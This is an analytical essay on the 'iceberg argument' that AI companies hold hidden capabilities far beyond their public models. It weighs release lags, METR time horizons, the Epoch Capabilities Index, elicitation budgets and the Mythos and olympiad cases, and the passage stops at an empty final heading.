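# The Iceberg Argument for AI Progress: Inferring Hidden Capabilities from Visible Ones

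## The argument and the background it needs

According to the iceberg argument, artificial intelligence (AI) companies show outsiders only the smaller part of what their systems can do. The conclusion drawn from this is that anyone who judges the state of AI from released products should assume that there are much larger capabilities that the public can't see.

People draw conclusions of different strength from this. The existence claim is only that some company privately holds a model stronger than any public one. The size claim is that the hidden part is much larger than the visible part. Someone can easily accept the existence claim and reject the size claim, but it is also easy to confuse the two without noticing. This matters for legislators, who will write rules too late if they ignore a large hidden part, or will write rules for models that don't exist if they wrongly assume there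 is one.

### Where the nine tenths comes from

An iceberg floats at the height where the water it pushes aside weighs as much as the whole iceberg. Ice has a density of about 917 kilograms per cubic metre and seawater about 1,025, so roughly 89% (917/1,025) of an iceberg's volume is under water, whatever its size or shape. A sailor who measured the volume of the tip could multiply it by about 8.5 to get the volume below the surface.

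The sailor can do this only because physics fixes the ratio. Someone who sees the top of a rock above the sea can be fairly sure there is more rock underneath, but can't tell how much.

For AI, the counterpart to the density ratio would need to be some regularity that keeps private models a fairly constant distance ahead of public ones. It could be a testing period of stable length, or competition that forces every company to release at about the same point. Unlike the height at which ice floats, this distance depends on companies' choices about what to release, but choices made under similar pressures can be regular enough to predict. Determining whether such a regularity exists requires evidence on release delays and unreleased models.

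### Who has made the argument

The name "iceberg argument" has no established author. Several people have made similar arguments for different purposes, and they disagree about what is hidden.

The journalist Garrison Lovely made an early version of the argument in TIME in January 2025, amid many headlines about AI progress stalling. Lovely (2025) argued in *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* that progress had moved to areas where most people don't look. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI agents fix real problems in open-source software, the top score had risen from 4.4% to about 72% in a year. On a set of very hard science questions, the best model had barely beaten chance in June 2023, but by September 2024 OpenAI's o1 outscored human experts. Most users didn't notice because they don't do graduate-level science.

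Those scores are now old, and they were never secret. OpenAI had announced the o3 model behind the 72% in December 2024, though many mainstream news sites didn't mention it. So most of what Lovely called invisible was public. Lovely goes further in places, warning that "the gap between AI's public face and its true capabilities is widening", but again supports this mostly with published research. The essay is good evidence that the public underrates AI, but weak evidence that companies are hiding anything.

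*The Hidden AI Frontier*, an August 2025 commentary by Acharya and Delaney in AI Frontiers, comes closest to the iceberg image because the capabilities it describes are hidden from the public. It opens with an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal level at the world's most prestigious mathematics competition and that the public would not get for months. Acharya and Delaney called this normal and wrote that systems "considerably ahead" of public ones increasingly stay inside the companies.

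Safety testing explains some of the delay, but the AI Frontiers essay puts more weight on a commercial motive. A model that speeds up AI research is very valuable to its owner, and selling access would give competitors the same advantage. As models get better at research, the motive to keep them private grows, so the gap between private and public models "could widen" and some important systems might never be released. This forecast has a plausible mechanism, but the essay does not measure the gap, and its main concern is that spies might steal private models or saboteurs might corrupt them. In November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones, which gave the claim support from inside the industry.

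In an older, vaguer version, military laboratories are decades ahead of anything the public knows about. This version circulates as folklore, without an author or a specific system to examine. It is also hard to reconcile with the hidden-frontier version. Acharya and Delaney worried that the US government could not see what private companies had built, while the folklore has the government far ahead of them. Both could be true if a secret programme existed that the rest of the government knew nothing about, but evidence for one version doesn't support the other, so a company holding a model back for six months doesn't show that the military is ahead.

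MIT's Iceberg Index is a different thing altogether: it estimates how much human work is exposed to AI.

### From training run to public release

A company first pretrains a model by feeding a very large body of text through a neural network and repeatedly adjusting the network to predict the text better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes this as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor, and regards most other techniques as ways to harness the intelligence that pretraining produces. Pretraining yields a base model, which can continue a piece of text but makes a poor assistant.

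The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the company gives the model tasks, scores its attempts and reinforces whatever led to good scores. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches models, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful, honest and harmless assistants.

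The company then has an internal model, one that it uses or tests but has not released to the public. Staff measure what the model can do, look for dangerous abilities and refine its behaviour. According to the AI Frontiers essay, the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months at this stage. Employees may also use the model in their work. In 2025 Google's engineers already had an internal-only coding assistant that the company had trained on its proprietary data.

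Before general release, a company often gives limited access to a few outsiders, such as chosen customers, an independent evaluator, or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests models for national security risks before deployment. The company may or may not go on to release the model publicly.

In practice the stages overlap. Some employees can be writing code with a model while others are still testing it, and a large company will have several models at different stages at once. The public can also learn about a model well before getting access to it, as happened with the mathematics model of 2025. The release lag, the time between a capability existing inside a company and its becoming public, is therefore shorter if "public" means known than if it means available.

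The capability gap is how much stronger the best internal model is than the best public one on the same date. Estimating it from the release lag, which is a length of time, requires a measure of capability and a rate of progress. Three measures are in common use.

### Time horizon

The evaluation group METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). They wanted to fix a familiar problem with benchmarks, that a test score is a poor guide to what a model could do in the world. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, including 66 short new ones. A model's time horizon is how long those people take on tasks that the model completes half the time.

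The procedure, as laid out in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, starts with hired professionals, who attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length. It runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

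P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a human expert time t, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. At t = h the chance is one half.

So the time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI can run by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model has even odds on every two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but it always solved about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

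The latest figures come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on November 20. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. METR needed the new tasks because its older set was unreliable above 16 hours.

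The doubling time matters a good deal for the iceberg argument. In August 2025, when the AI Frontiers essay appeared, the accepted figure was about seven months. At that rate, a model six months ahead of the public would have had about 1.8 times the public time horizon. At 3.6 months per doubling, the same six months is worth a factor of about 3.2. The capability gap can therefore grow while companies hold models back for no longer than before. (This assumes that private models improve along the same trend as public ones, which is itself something to check.)

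The doubling time looks more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by a LessWrong user, ErnestScribbler (2026), carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the normal spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

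Equal multiples of the time horizon also don't represent equal gains in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for an AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A private model with three times the horizon may be a little better or a lot better, depending on how long the horizon is.

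METR's tasks, unlike most jobs, are self-contained and have success criteria that a computer can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with what OpenAI and Google have disclosed about AI on their own staff's work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-style figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Naam extrapolated those figures from another index, so the exact multiples deserve caution, but a discrepancy that large is hard to attribute to noise. A 27-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an AI can do three days of an engineer's ordinary work.

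METR sometimes tests models before release, but its policy is to publish an estimate once the model is public. Its time-horizon curve therefore shows visible capability by design.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Once the best models all score near 100% on a benchmark, it can no longer be used to distinguish them. The ECI avoids this problem by linking benchmarks through models that were tested on more than one of them. If an old model was tested on benchmarks A and B, and a new model on B and C, then B connects the two models. Repeating this over many models yields a difficulty for each benchmark and a score for each model, and a model earns a higher score by doing better on harder benchmarks.

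The scale is arbitrary, like a temperature scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index's developers chose to set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, at its medium setting, at 150. A different choice of anchors would change the percentage difference between the two scores, so GPT-5 is not 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in any meaningful sense. The ECI can show that a private model is ahead and by how many points, but not that nine tenths of anything is hidden, because fractions of an ECI score are meaningless.

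### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. For each small piece of a text (a token), the model assigns a probability to what actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(token i | the tokens before it)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss L of about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. Perplexity is e raised to the power L, so here it is 2, which is the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely options. Researchers therefore also call the loss log-perplexity.

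OpenAI published this figure in November 2026 for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out text from its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

Loss does not reflect anything that happens after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although they are almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. Comparing losses between companies is even harder, because companies split text into tokens differently and test on different data. But a company can measure a base model's loss as soon as pretraining ends, months before anyone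 outside could try the finished system, and can publish it without giving anyone access to the model.

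## What "hidden capability" can mean

People call at least five different things hidden. A company may have an unreleased model. A released model may have abilities that nobody has drawn out, or that the version on sale suppresses. A company may know a training method that its competitors don't. Researchers may have published a result that most people never noticed. And a company may have a failed or abandoned project that outsiders mistake for a secret success.

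These kinds of hidden capability differ in who could discover them and how soon, and in whether they raise the private frontier, meaning the most any company can do with the models it has.

| What is hidden | Who could discover it | How fast | Does it put the private frontier higher than it looks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | Staff, early customers, outside evaluators | Weeks to months, through a leak, published results or a release | Yes, if the model beats the public ones |
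| Unelicited ability in released models | Anyone who can pay for enough testing | Days to weeks, once someone tries | Only if the company gets more out of the model than outsiders can |
| Suppressed ability in released models | Mostly the company and its chosen partners | When the company discloses it or lifts the limits | Yes, for whatever the limits block |
| Secret training methods | Staff, and competitors who find the same method | Often months | Only once the company has trained a model with the method |
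| Overlooked publications | Anyone who reads them | At once | No |
| Failed or abandoned work | Staff | Perhaps never | No |

Buck's *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives two examples of secret methods. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which show how to divide computing power between a bigger model and more training data, before DeepMind published them. OpenAI was also secretive at first about using reinforcement learning on models that reason in writing before they answer. That method produced o1, so treating the secret method and the secret model as two pieces of hidden capability would have meant counting the same thing twice.

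Overlooked publications are not evidence that private models are ahead of public ones, but they explain much of the surprise people feel about AI. Academic papers also lag. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, measures how far published tests trail what the best models can do. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports the audit's main result, a median shortfall of 10.85 ECI points at the time of evaluation across 4,766 papers. That is a little over half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Someone who learned about AI only from these papers would underrate it even if every company released every model as soon as it finished training.

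### How elicitation works

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. A language model only produces text, so what it achieves depends heavily on the set-up around it. For an agent, the usual steps are these:

1. The tester puts the model in a scaffold, a program that passes the model's commands to tools such as a command line and returns the results.
2. The tester sets a budget in tokens, and the model works until it finishes or the budget runs out.
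3. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when the record of its work gets too long, the scaffold replaces the older part with a summary.
4. The model submits an answer and may then correct it or try a different approach.

None of this changes the model itself. Testers sometimes also change the model by training it further on similar tasks. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) used these steps in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. They allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt on most tests, had the scaffold summarise the record once it passed 130,000 tokens, and let models submit up to 999 answers.

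The largest measured gain comes from hacking tasks, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden string of text. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the limit AISI had normally used, 2.5 million tokens per attempt, with a limit of 50 million. With the higher limit, the length of task that the best models complete 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI had earlier estimated, using the lower limit, that this length doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, the same increase would have taken about 13 months of new models, but AISI achieved it by letting existing models work for longer.

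The small budget had such a large effect because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI estimates that an agent needs millions of tokens for work that takes a skilled human an hour, and billions for work that takes a week, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. A fixed limit also makes progress look slower than it is, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. AISI's trend for the past year was about 60% steeper at the large budget than at the small one.

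Hacking is a favourable case, though. AISI told the models whether they had succeeded, which is realistic for breaking into something but not for writing a good legal brief. McFadyen and colleagues also counted an attempt as a success if any of its submissions was correct, so some of the gain from longer runs on their other tests comes from more guesses.

Testers have known for years that how a model is set up affects its test results. According to *Frontier Lag*, METR showed in 2024 that on certain agent tasks, better elicitation made a much bigger difference than changing model versions. Starace cites a 2025 forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

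The effect did not fade as models improved, contrary to Starace's prediction. The test used three scaffolds and five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. On the harder tasks, changing the scaffold moved the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable Anthropic model in the test, by 28 percentage points. This excludes runs affected by a software fault. Counting those as wrong answers cuts the difference to 14 points, which is still more than many new models gain over their predecessors. The simplest scaffold also had a different web tool from the other two, which may explain part of the difference.

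A scaffold can also add ability that the model never had. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), other AI models built scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, a small model that averaged 48.8% without one. With the best of these scaffolds, it outscored on all four benchmarks a much larger model that had no scaffold. But the builder had worked out part of the reasoning beforehand and written it into the scaffold as fixed steps. The result therefore shows what the model and scaffold can do together, but doesn't show that the model already had this ability.

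### Ability that the company suppresses

A company can also limit what a released model can do, usually to save money. *AI in 2025*, the editorial of an annual review of AI safety research, argues that cost-cutting probably obscures what the best models can do. Companies sell small models trained to imitate large ones (distillation). They also store a model's numbers with less precision, limit how long it reasons, and send some questions to a cheaper model. The editorial distinguishes the capability ceiling, which ignores cost, from the "productisable ceiling", what a company can afford to sell. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 after about three months, presumably because it cost too much to run, though it may well have stayed useful inside the company.

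This is plausible, but the editorial describes itself as subjective impressions and doesn't estimate how much ability is lost. Outsiders can measure some of the loss, for instance by running the same model with short and long reasoning, but not the part caused by distillation, because the large original model is unreleased.

Companies also suppress abilities for safety. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5 to the public and as Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 uses separate AI systems called classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When they detect one, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions, and in the rest Fable 5 performs about as well as Mythos 5.

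Anthropic said Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. An outsider who ran a hacking test on Fable 5 would mostly be measuring Opus 4.8. Public testing can therefore miss a large ability in a model that anyone can buy, although Anthropic had announced this restriction and the reason for it.

### Knowledge without access: the Mythos case

Buck guesses that the private information an AI company employee gets is about as useful as seeing 2.5 months into the future, which is close to the median view of the company staff Buck asked. The estimate deliberately excludes the advantage of being able to use the newest models. People may learn what a model can do and get to use it at different times, and for Claude Mythos Preview these were months apart.

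Anthropic published results for Mythos six weeks after deploying it internally, not one month as Buck writes. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), staff got the first early version on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour safety review. The card, with test results and a detailed account of the model's faults, came out on April 7. Outsiders had already learned of the model by accident, when Nolan reported it on March 26 after a data leak (*Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*, 2026).

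Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview, largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave it only to selected partners for defensive work. AISI also tested the model, and reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that it succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. So people without access to Mythos Preview could know quite precisely what it could do, without having to rely on Anthropic's word.

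Published test results can go out of date quickly because they cover one version of a model, and a company can keep improving a model that it withholds. Mythos Preview failed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in AISI's first test, but The Decoder later reported that a newer version of the same model had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

Fable 5 became generally available on June 9. Anthropic expected users to find the underlying model comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, so the public now had that level of ability outside the blocked topics. According to an Anthropic notice quoted by Willison (2026), the company suspended both models on June 12 to comply with US export controls and restored them on July 1. During those 19 days, outsiders knew as much about the models as before but could not use either one. On September 1, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models,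 cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that an improved Fable was generally available, while the matching Mythos was still limited to vetted partners.

The release lag for this one level of capability is therefore 30 days, six weeks or fifteen weeks, depending on whether it ends at the leak, the published results or general use. For hacking, the lag had not ended by September. All of these lags start on February 24, when only an early version existed, but the published results come from the final version, so the true lags may be a little shorter.

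Mythos Preview counts as hidden capability only until April 7. In May, someone could correctly argue that Anthropic had a much better model than the public could use, and cite the system card as evidence. They would have needed different evidence to argue that Anthropic had a much better model than the public knew about.

### A public model with a hundred times the budget

Suppose a company runs a model anyone can buy internally, with a hundred times the usual computing power. The model is public, but nobody outside the company has seen how it performs with that much computing power.

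How much better it performs depends on the task. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that performance on simulated attacks rises with the logarithm of the budget, with no plateau in sight. As a formula,

S(B) = S(B₀) + b · log₂(B/B₀)

where S is the success rate in percent, B₀ is the usual budget, B is the larger one, and b is the number of percentage points that each doubling adds. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the illustration is a model that goes from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, so b is about 5.4. A hundredfold budget is 6.6 doublings and would add about 36 points. The formula obviously fails as success approaches 100%.

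It also fails where extra work doesn't help. McFadyen and colleagues tested increases of about this size on released models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, increasing the budget 78-fold raised scores by 11.9 points on average, or by 8.3 when the models weren't told whether their answers were right. On HealthBench, which tests answers to medical questions, increasing it more than 600-fold raised scores by 0.3 points.

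The extra performance is hidden only if outsiders couldn't get it too. AISI's runs with 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average. If cost rises in proportion, a run with 250 million tokens, a hundred times AISI's old limit, would cost about $50. Many outsiders can afford that, so the extra performance is visible capability, even if nobody has looked for it yet.

A capability becomes hidden when the company uses something that outsiders can't buy. It might remove a reasoning limit that applies to every customer, switch off the classifiers, or coordinate thousands of copies with an unreleased program. Price can have the same effect. If one attempt costs $10,000, a company can run a thousand to see what happens, but hardly any university can. There is no sharp line between hidden and visible capabilities, and a claim about what a model can secretly do means little unless it states the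 budget.

This case does give the iceberg argument some support. Because newer models gain more from extra tokens, an unreleased model's lead over the public ones may be larger at high token budgets than at the budgets testers normally use. A company that can afford to run its best model for a long time would then be further ahead than one would infer from ordinary benchmark scores.

### Evidence for one sense, conclusions about another

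One row in Anthropic's system card shows how easily a difference in elicitation can look like a difference between models. The task was to speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy calculation on an AI chip. With the standard scaffold, the withheld Mythos Preview made the kernel 399 times faster and the already released Opus 4.6 only 190 times, which makes Mythos look twice as good. With an experimental scaffold, Opus 4.6 reached 427 times. Mythos may still be the better model, since these are best results on a single task and it led on the others that Anthropic reported. But anyone who compares a company's best internal result with a public model on default settings may be measuring the effect of the scaffold rather than a difference between the models.

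The same confusion could make the private lead look enormous. A model six months ahead of the public would have about 3.2 times the public time horizon at METR's latest rate of progress, and AISI's larger budget multiplied the hacking horizon by seven. It is tempting to multiply the two and conclude that companies are 22 times ahead. However, outsiders can pay for the larger budget as well, and once both sides do, the factor of seven largely cancels. (The two horizons also cover different tasks and success rates.)

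The figure of 10.85 ECI points from *Frontier Lag* measures how far academic papers are behind, but it could similarly be misused as an estimate of how far ahead the companies are.

People who doubt the iceberg argument can make the opposite mistake. Buck observes that companies now tend to release models soon after training and testing them, which is a good reason to expect few unreleased models far ahead of the public ones. But we can't infer from this what those companies have blocked in the models they release, or what a released model could do with a budget that nobody outside the companies has tried.

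## The premises, and what follows from them

The iceberg argument rests on four premises:

1. Whatever a company releases existed inside the company first.
2. Companies disclose only part of what they have.
3. The undisclosed part is stronger than the disclosed part, and not merely different, narrower or worse.
4. Outsiders can work out the size of the undisclosed part from the part they see.

The claim that some company privately holds a model stronger than any public one needs little beyond premise 1 and the fact that companies keep working after a release. The claim that the hidden part of AI progress is much larger than the visible part also needs premises 3 and 4, which are considerably harder to defend.

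### Why something stronger usually exists

Nobody can release a model before training it, so premise 1 is close to a truism. Staff also learn what a model can do before customers can use it. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who wrote that people at a leading company usually know where the frontier is "months before anyone else".

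The premise holds for models but not for everything people do with them. Outsiders can give a released model a larger budget or a better scaffold and get results that its developer had not seen. This doesn't weaken the iceberg argument much, because the developer can copy their methods.

A more serious limitation is that premise 1 gives no length of time. A company keeps a copy of every model it sells, so its best model is at least as good as its best public model, but the two may be the same. If a company releases its best model and has nothing better in training yet, the existence claim is false for that company until it builds something better.

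Suppose a company finishes a new model every R months, each better than the last, and releases each one L months after finishing it. If L is shorter than R, the company has a private model stronger than its public ones for a fraction L/R of the time. With a new model every three months and six weeks of testing before release, that is half the time. If L is longer than R, it always has one. Half-trained models that already beat the public ones would raise the fraction.

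The existence claim is about the whole industry, so it is true if even one company holds a model stronger than every public one. If three companies each held such a model half the time, independently of one another, at least one of them would hold one seven eighths of the time. Their timing isn't independent, because companies watch each other's releases, but it would still be an odd coincidence if none of them had anything better at a given moment. Even someone with no inside information can therefore safely assume on most days that the existence claim is true.

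A private model at a trailing company usually doesn't raise the frontier, however. It does so only if it is further ahead of the company's own public model than that model is behind the best public one. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, or 8 ECI points. If a developer's public model is four months behind the best one, and its unreleased model is 2.5 months ahead of its public one, the unreleased model is still a month and a half behind the best public model.

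So adding up secret models across the industry is a mistake, because ten companies with secret models may have only one or two between them that would surprise anybody.

### What companies leave out

There is direct evidence for premise 2. In autumn 2026, METR got unusually deep access to Anthropic to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published report, and METR had the right to disclose that information had been removed. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers.

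Pretraining loss is another example. Kaplan writes that companies rarely share this kind of data. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki acknowledged that publishing it "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand".

But a company can keep information about a model secret without hiding how strong the model is. METR was still free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic's redactions were meant to remove whatever would help a competitor, which could be a training method or a staffing decision as easily as a test score. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong user's notes on the METR report, points to a line in which an Anthropic researcher's favoured explanation of the data appears only as "redacted non-AI factor", so at least one redaction covers something other than what AI did.

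Companies also disclose more about unreleased models than premise 2 might suggest. OpenAI's published loss figures included one for an internal model, which Cotra and Denain plotted as a hollow square and left out when they fitted the trend. A company with a good result often wants customers, investors and recruits to know about it, so silence may mean it has little to announce.

The existence claim doesn't need premise 2, since a company can disclose that it is withholding a stronger model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Premise 2 matters more for the size claim, because if companies disclosed everything, outsiders could look up the capability gap instead of inferring it.

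### Stronger, or only different

One argument for premise 3 is that unreleased models are mostly newer than released ones, and newer models usually benefit from more computing power and better methods. Another is that the commercial motive for secrecy that the AI Frontiers essay describes applies most strongly to the best models.

But companies also keep their failed models. The same essay mentions that in July 2025 a US government staffer accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Most of them were presumably test versions, small models and failed experiments, since no company has 52 models that are each better than its flagship. Companies choose what to release partly by quality, so the typical unreleased model may well be worse than the public ones.

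This doesn't necessarily defeat the iceberg argument, because only the best hidden model matters. But even a stronger hidden model may be only slightly stronger. METR's report on Anthropic charted capability scores for public and unreleased models on a variant of the ECI. dprkay noticed that two of the unreleased models had the same dates as public ones and scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. At the chart's recent trend of 29 points a year, that is about three weeks of progress. dprkay made the natural guess that the unreleased models and their public counterparts were different versions of the same pretrained models. These unreleased models fit premise 3 but don't support the size claim.

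Calling one model "stronger" than another also assumes a single scale. A model is stronger without qualification only if it is at least as good at everything and better at something. If it writes better proofs but worse emails, whether it is stronger depends on how much weight each gets. Many comparisons between a polished product and a research prototype are mixed in this way. An index such as the ECI supplies weights, but someone with different needs could reasonably choose others.

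### The 2025 olympiad model

The best-known hidden model of 2025 illustrates the difficulty. That July, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, a discussion thread, reproduces the announcement by Alexander Wei, who led the work. The model worked under the same conditions as the contestants: two sessions of four and a half hours, no tools or internet, and proofs written in ordinary language. It solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42. OpenAI arranged the grading itself, hiring three former medallists who had to agree on each score.

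Wei called it an experimental research model and wrote that OpenAI had no plans to release anything with this level of mathematical ability for several months. GPT-5, which came out a few weeks later, was a different model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a statement similar to Wei's, and a reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog concluded from it that GPT-5 "may be significantly behind what they have internally".

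The reader was right about mathematical proofs. It is less clear whether OpenAI had a model that was well ahead in general, and the team's own account contains evidence for and against it.

Wei, Brown and their colleague Sheryl Hsu gave that account in an interview, Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. They trained a language model on tasks whose answers are hard to check, let it think for hours, and ran several agents in parallel, rather than building a special-purpose mathematics system. Brown said OpenAI had used all these techniques in other systems or planned to. This favours premise 3, because general methods should eventually improve performance outside mathematics too.

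But the model was far from being a product. Wei described the style of its proofs as "a little atrocious", since a core team of three on a two-month sprint hadn't spent much effort on readability. It produced no answer to problem six despite using a lot of computing power, and Wei said it was still weak at hard combinatorics, roughly the mathematics of counting and arranging things. Jerry Tworek, another OpenAI researcher, later promised a "much better version" in the coming months. According to The Decoder, he said that public releases need a lot of polish, and that the new version would fix only some of the limitations of existing models. In July 2025, ChatGPT would probably still have been better for a quick answer or a readable email, even for OpenAI employees.

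Brown wrote that the result was brand new and had surprised many of OpenAI's own researchers. About two months before the contest, a colleague told Brown there was "really no chance" of gold and would have taken two-to-one odds against it. Outsiders were not obviously worse informed. A commenter in the discussion thread recalled that a public prediction market on the question had stood at around 40% before the announcement, though the two figures come from different dates and so don't show that outsiders forecast better. OpenAI announced the result within days of the contest, so the public learned of the capability months before it became available.

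Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Google announced that an advanced version of Gemini had also solved five problems, a result the olympiad's coordinators had officially graded. Google planned to give the model to trusted testers, including mathematicians, before its paying subscribers. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a system of this level to the public before either of them, apparently the first that anyone could use. A company can decide when to release its own model but can't stop a competitor from releasing an equivalent one, which limits how long a hidden lead can last.

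The hidden model's lead was also somewhat smaller than its gold medal suggested. Commenters pointed out that problem three was unusually easy that year and that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a public model, could already solve it some of the time. Because medals depend on a score threshold, a modest improvement can be enough to win one. Someone who knew only which models had won gold would have overestimated the gap between the hidden model and the public ones.

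### How large a gap a delay produces

Premise 4 requires a rule for inferring hidden capabilities from visible ones. The case for such a rule is that AI progress has been fairly regular. METR's time horizon has grown roughly exponentially for years, and two companies reached olympiad gold in the same month. If private models follow the same path as public ones but are further along it, an outsider who knows the release delay and the speed of progress can calculate the gap between them.

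Let C(t) be the time horizon of the best private model in month t. Assume that it doubles every D months:

C(t) = C(0) · 2^(t/D)

Assume also that the best public model always has the time horizon that the best private model had L months earlier, which is C(t − L). The capability gap, as a ratio, is then

C(t) / C(t − L) = 2^(L/D)

Both C(0) and t cancel out. The gap depends only on the release lag and the speed of progress, and the level of the public models makes no difference to it. With the doubling time of 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026, and with the older figure of seven months, the formula gives these gaps:

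| Release lag L | Gap if capability doubles every 3.6 months | Gap if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 2.5 months | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 10 months | 6.9 times | 2.7 times |

The density of ice determines how much of an iceberg is underwater, but nothing in the table similarly fixes the gap between a company's visible and hidden capabilities. Two companies that hold models back for the same length of time will have different gaps if they improve at different speeds, and a company's gap will change if its testing takes longer or its research speeds up.

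The formula also makes the size claim precise enough to test. The hidden part is larger than the visible part only if the best private model has more than twice the public time horizon, which requires the lag L to be longer than the doubling time D. At the current pace, that means a lag of more than 3.6 months. A real iceberg is about 9.5 times the size of its tip. To match that, the lag would have to be about 3.25 doubling times, which is nearly a year at the current pace and nearly two years at the older one. Nobody can determine whether companies hold their best models back that long from the public models alone, without evidence about release lags.

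Even a gap of 9.5 would mean only that the private model can do tasks that take people 9.5 times as long, and Fithian's results are a reason not to read that as 9.5 times as capable. On other scales, such as ECI, the gap is a number of points rather than a multiple. Epoch AI's figures for open models, four months and 8 points, work out to 2 ECI points per month. If private models were six months ahead at the same rate, they would be 12 points ahead, whatever the public score was. The same six-month lead could therefore be described as "three times better" on one scale and "12 points better" on another.

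### Where the formula misleads

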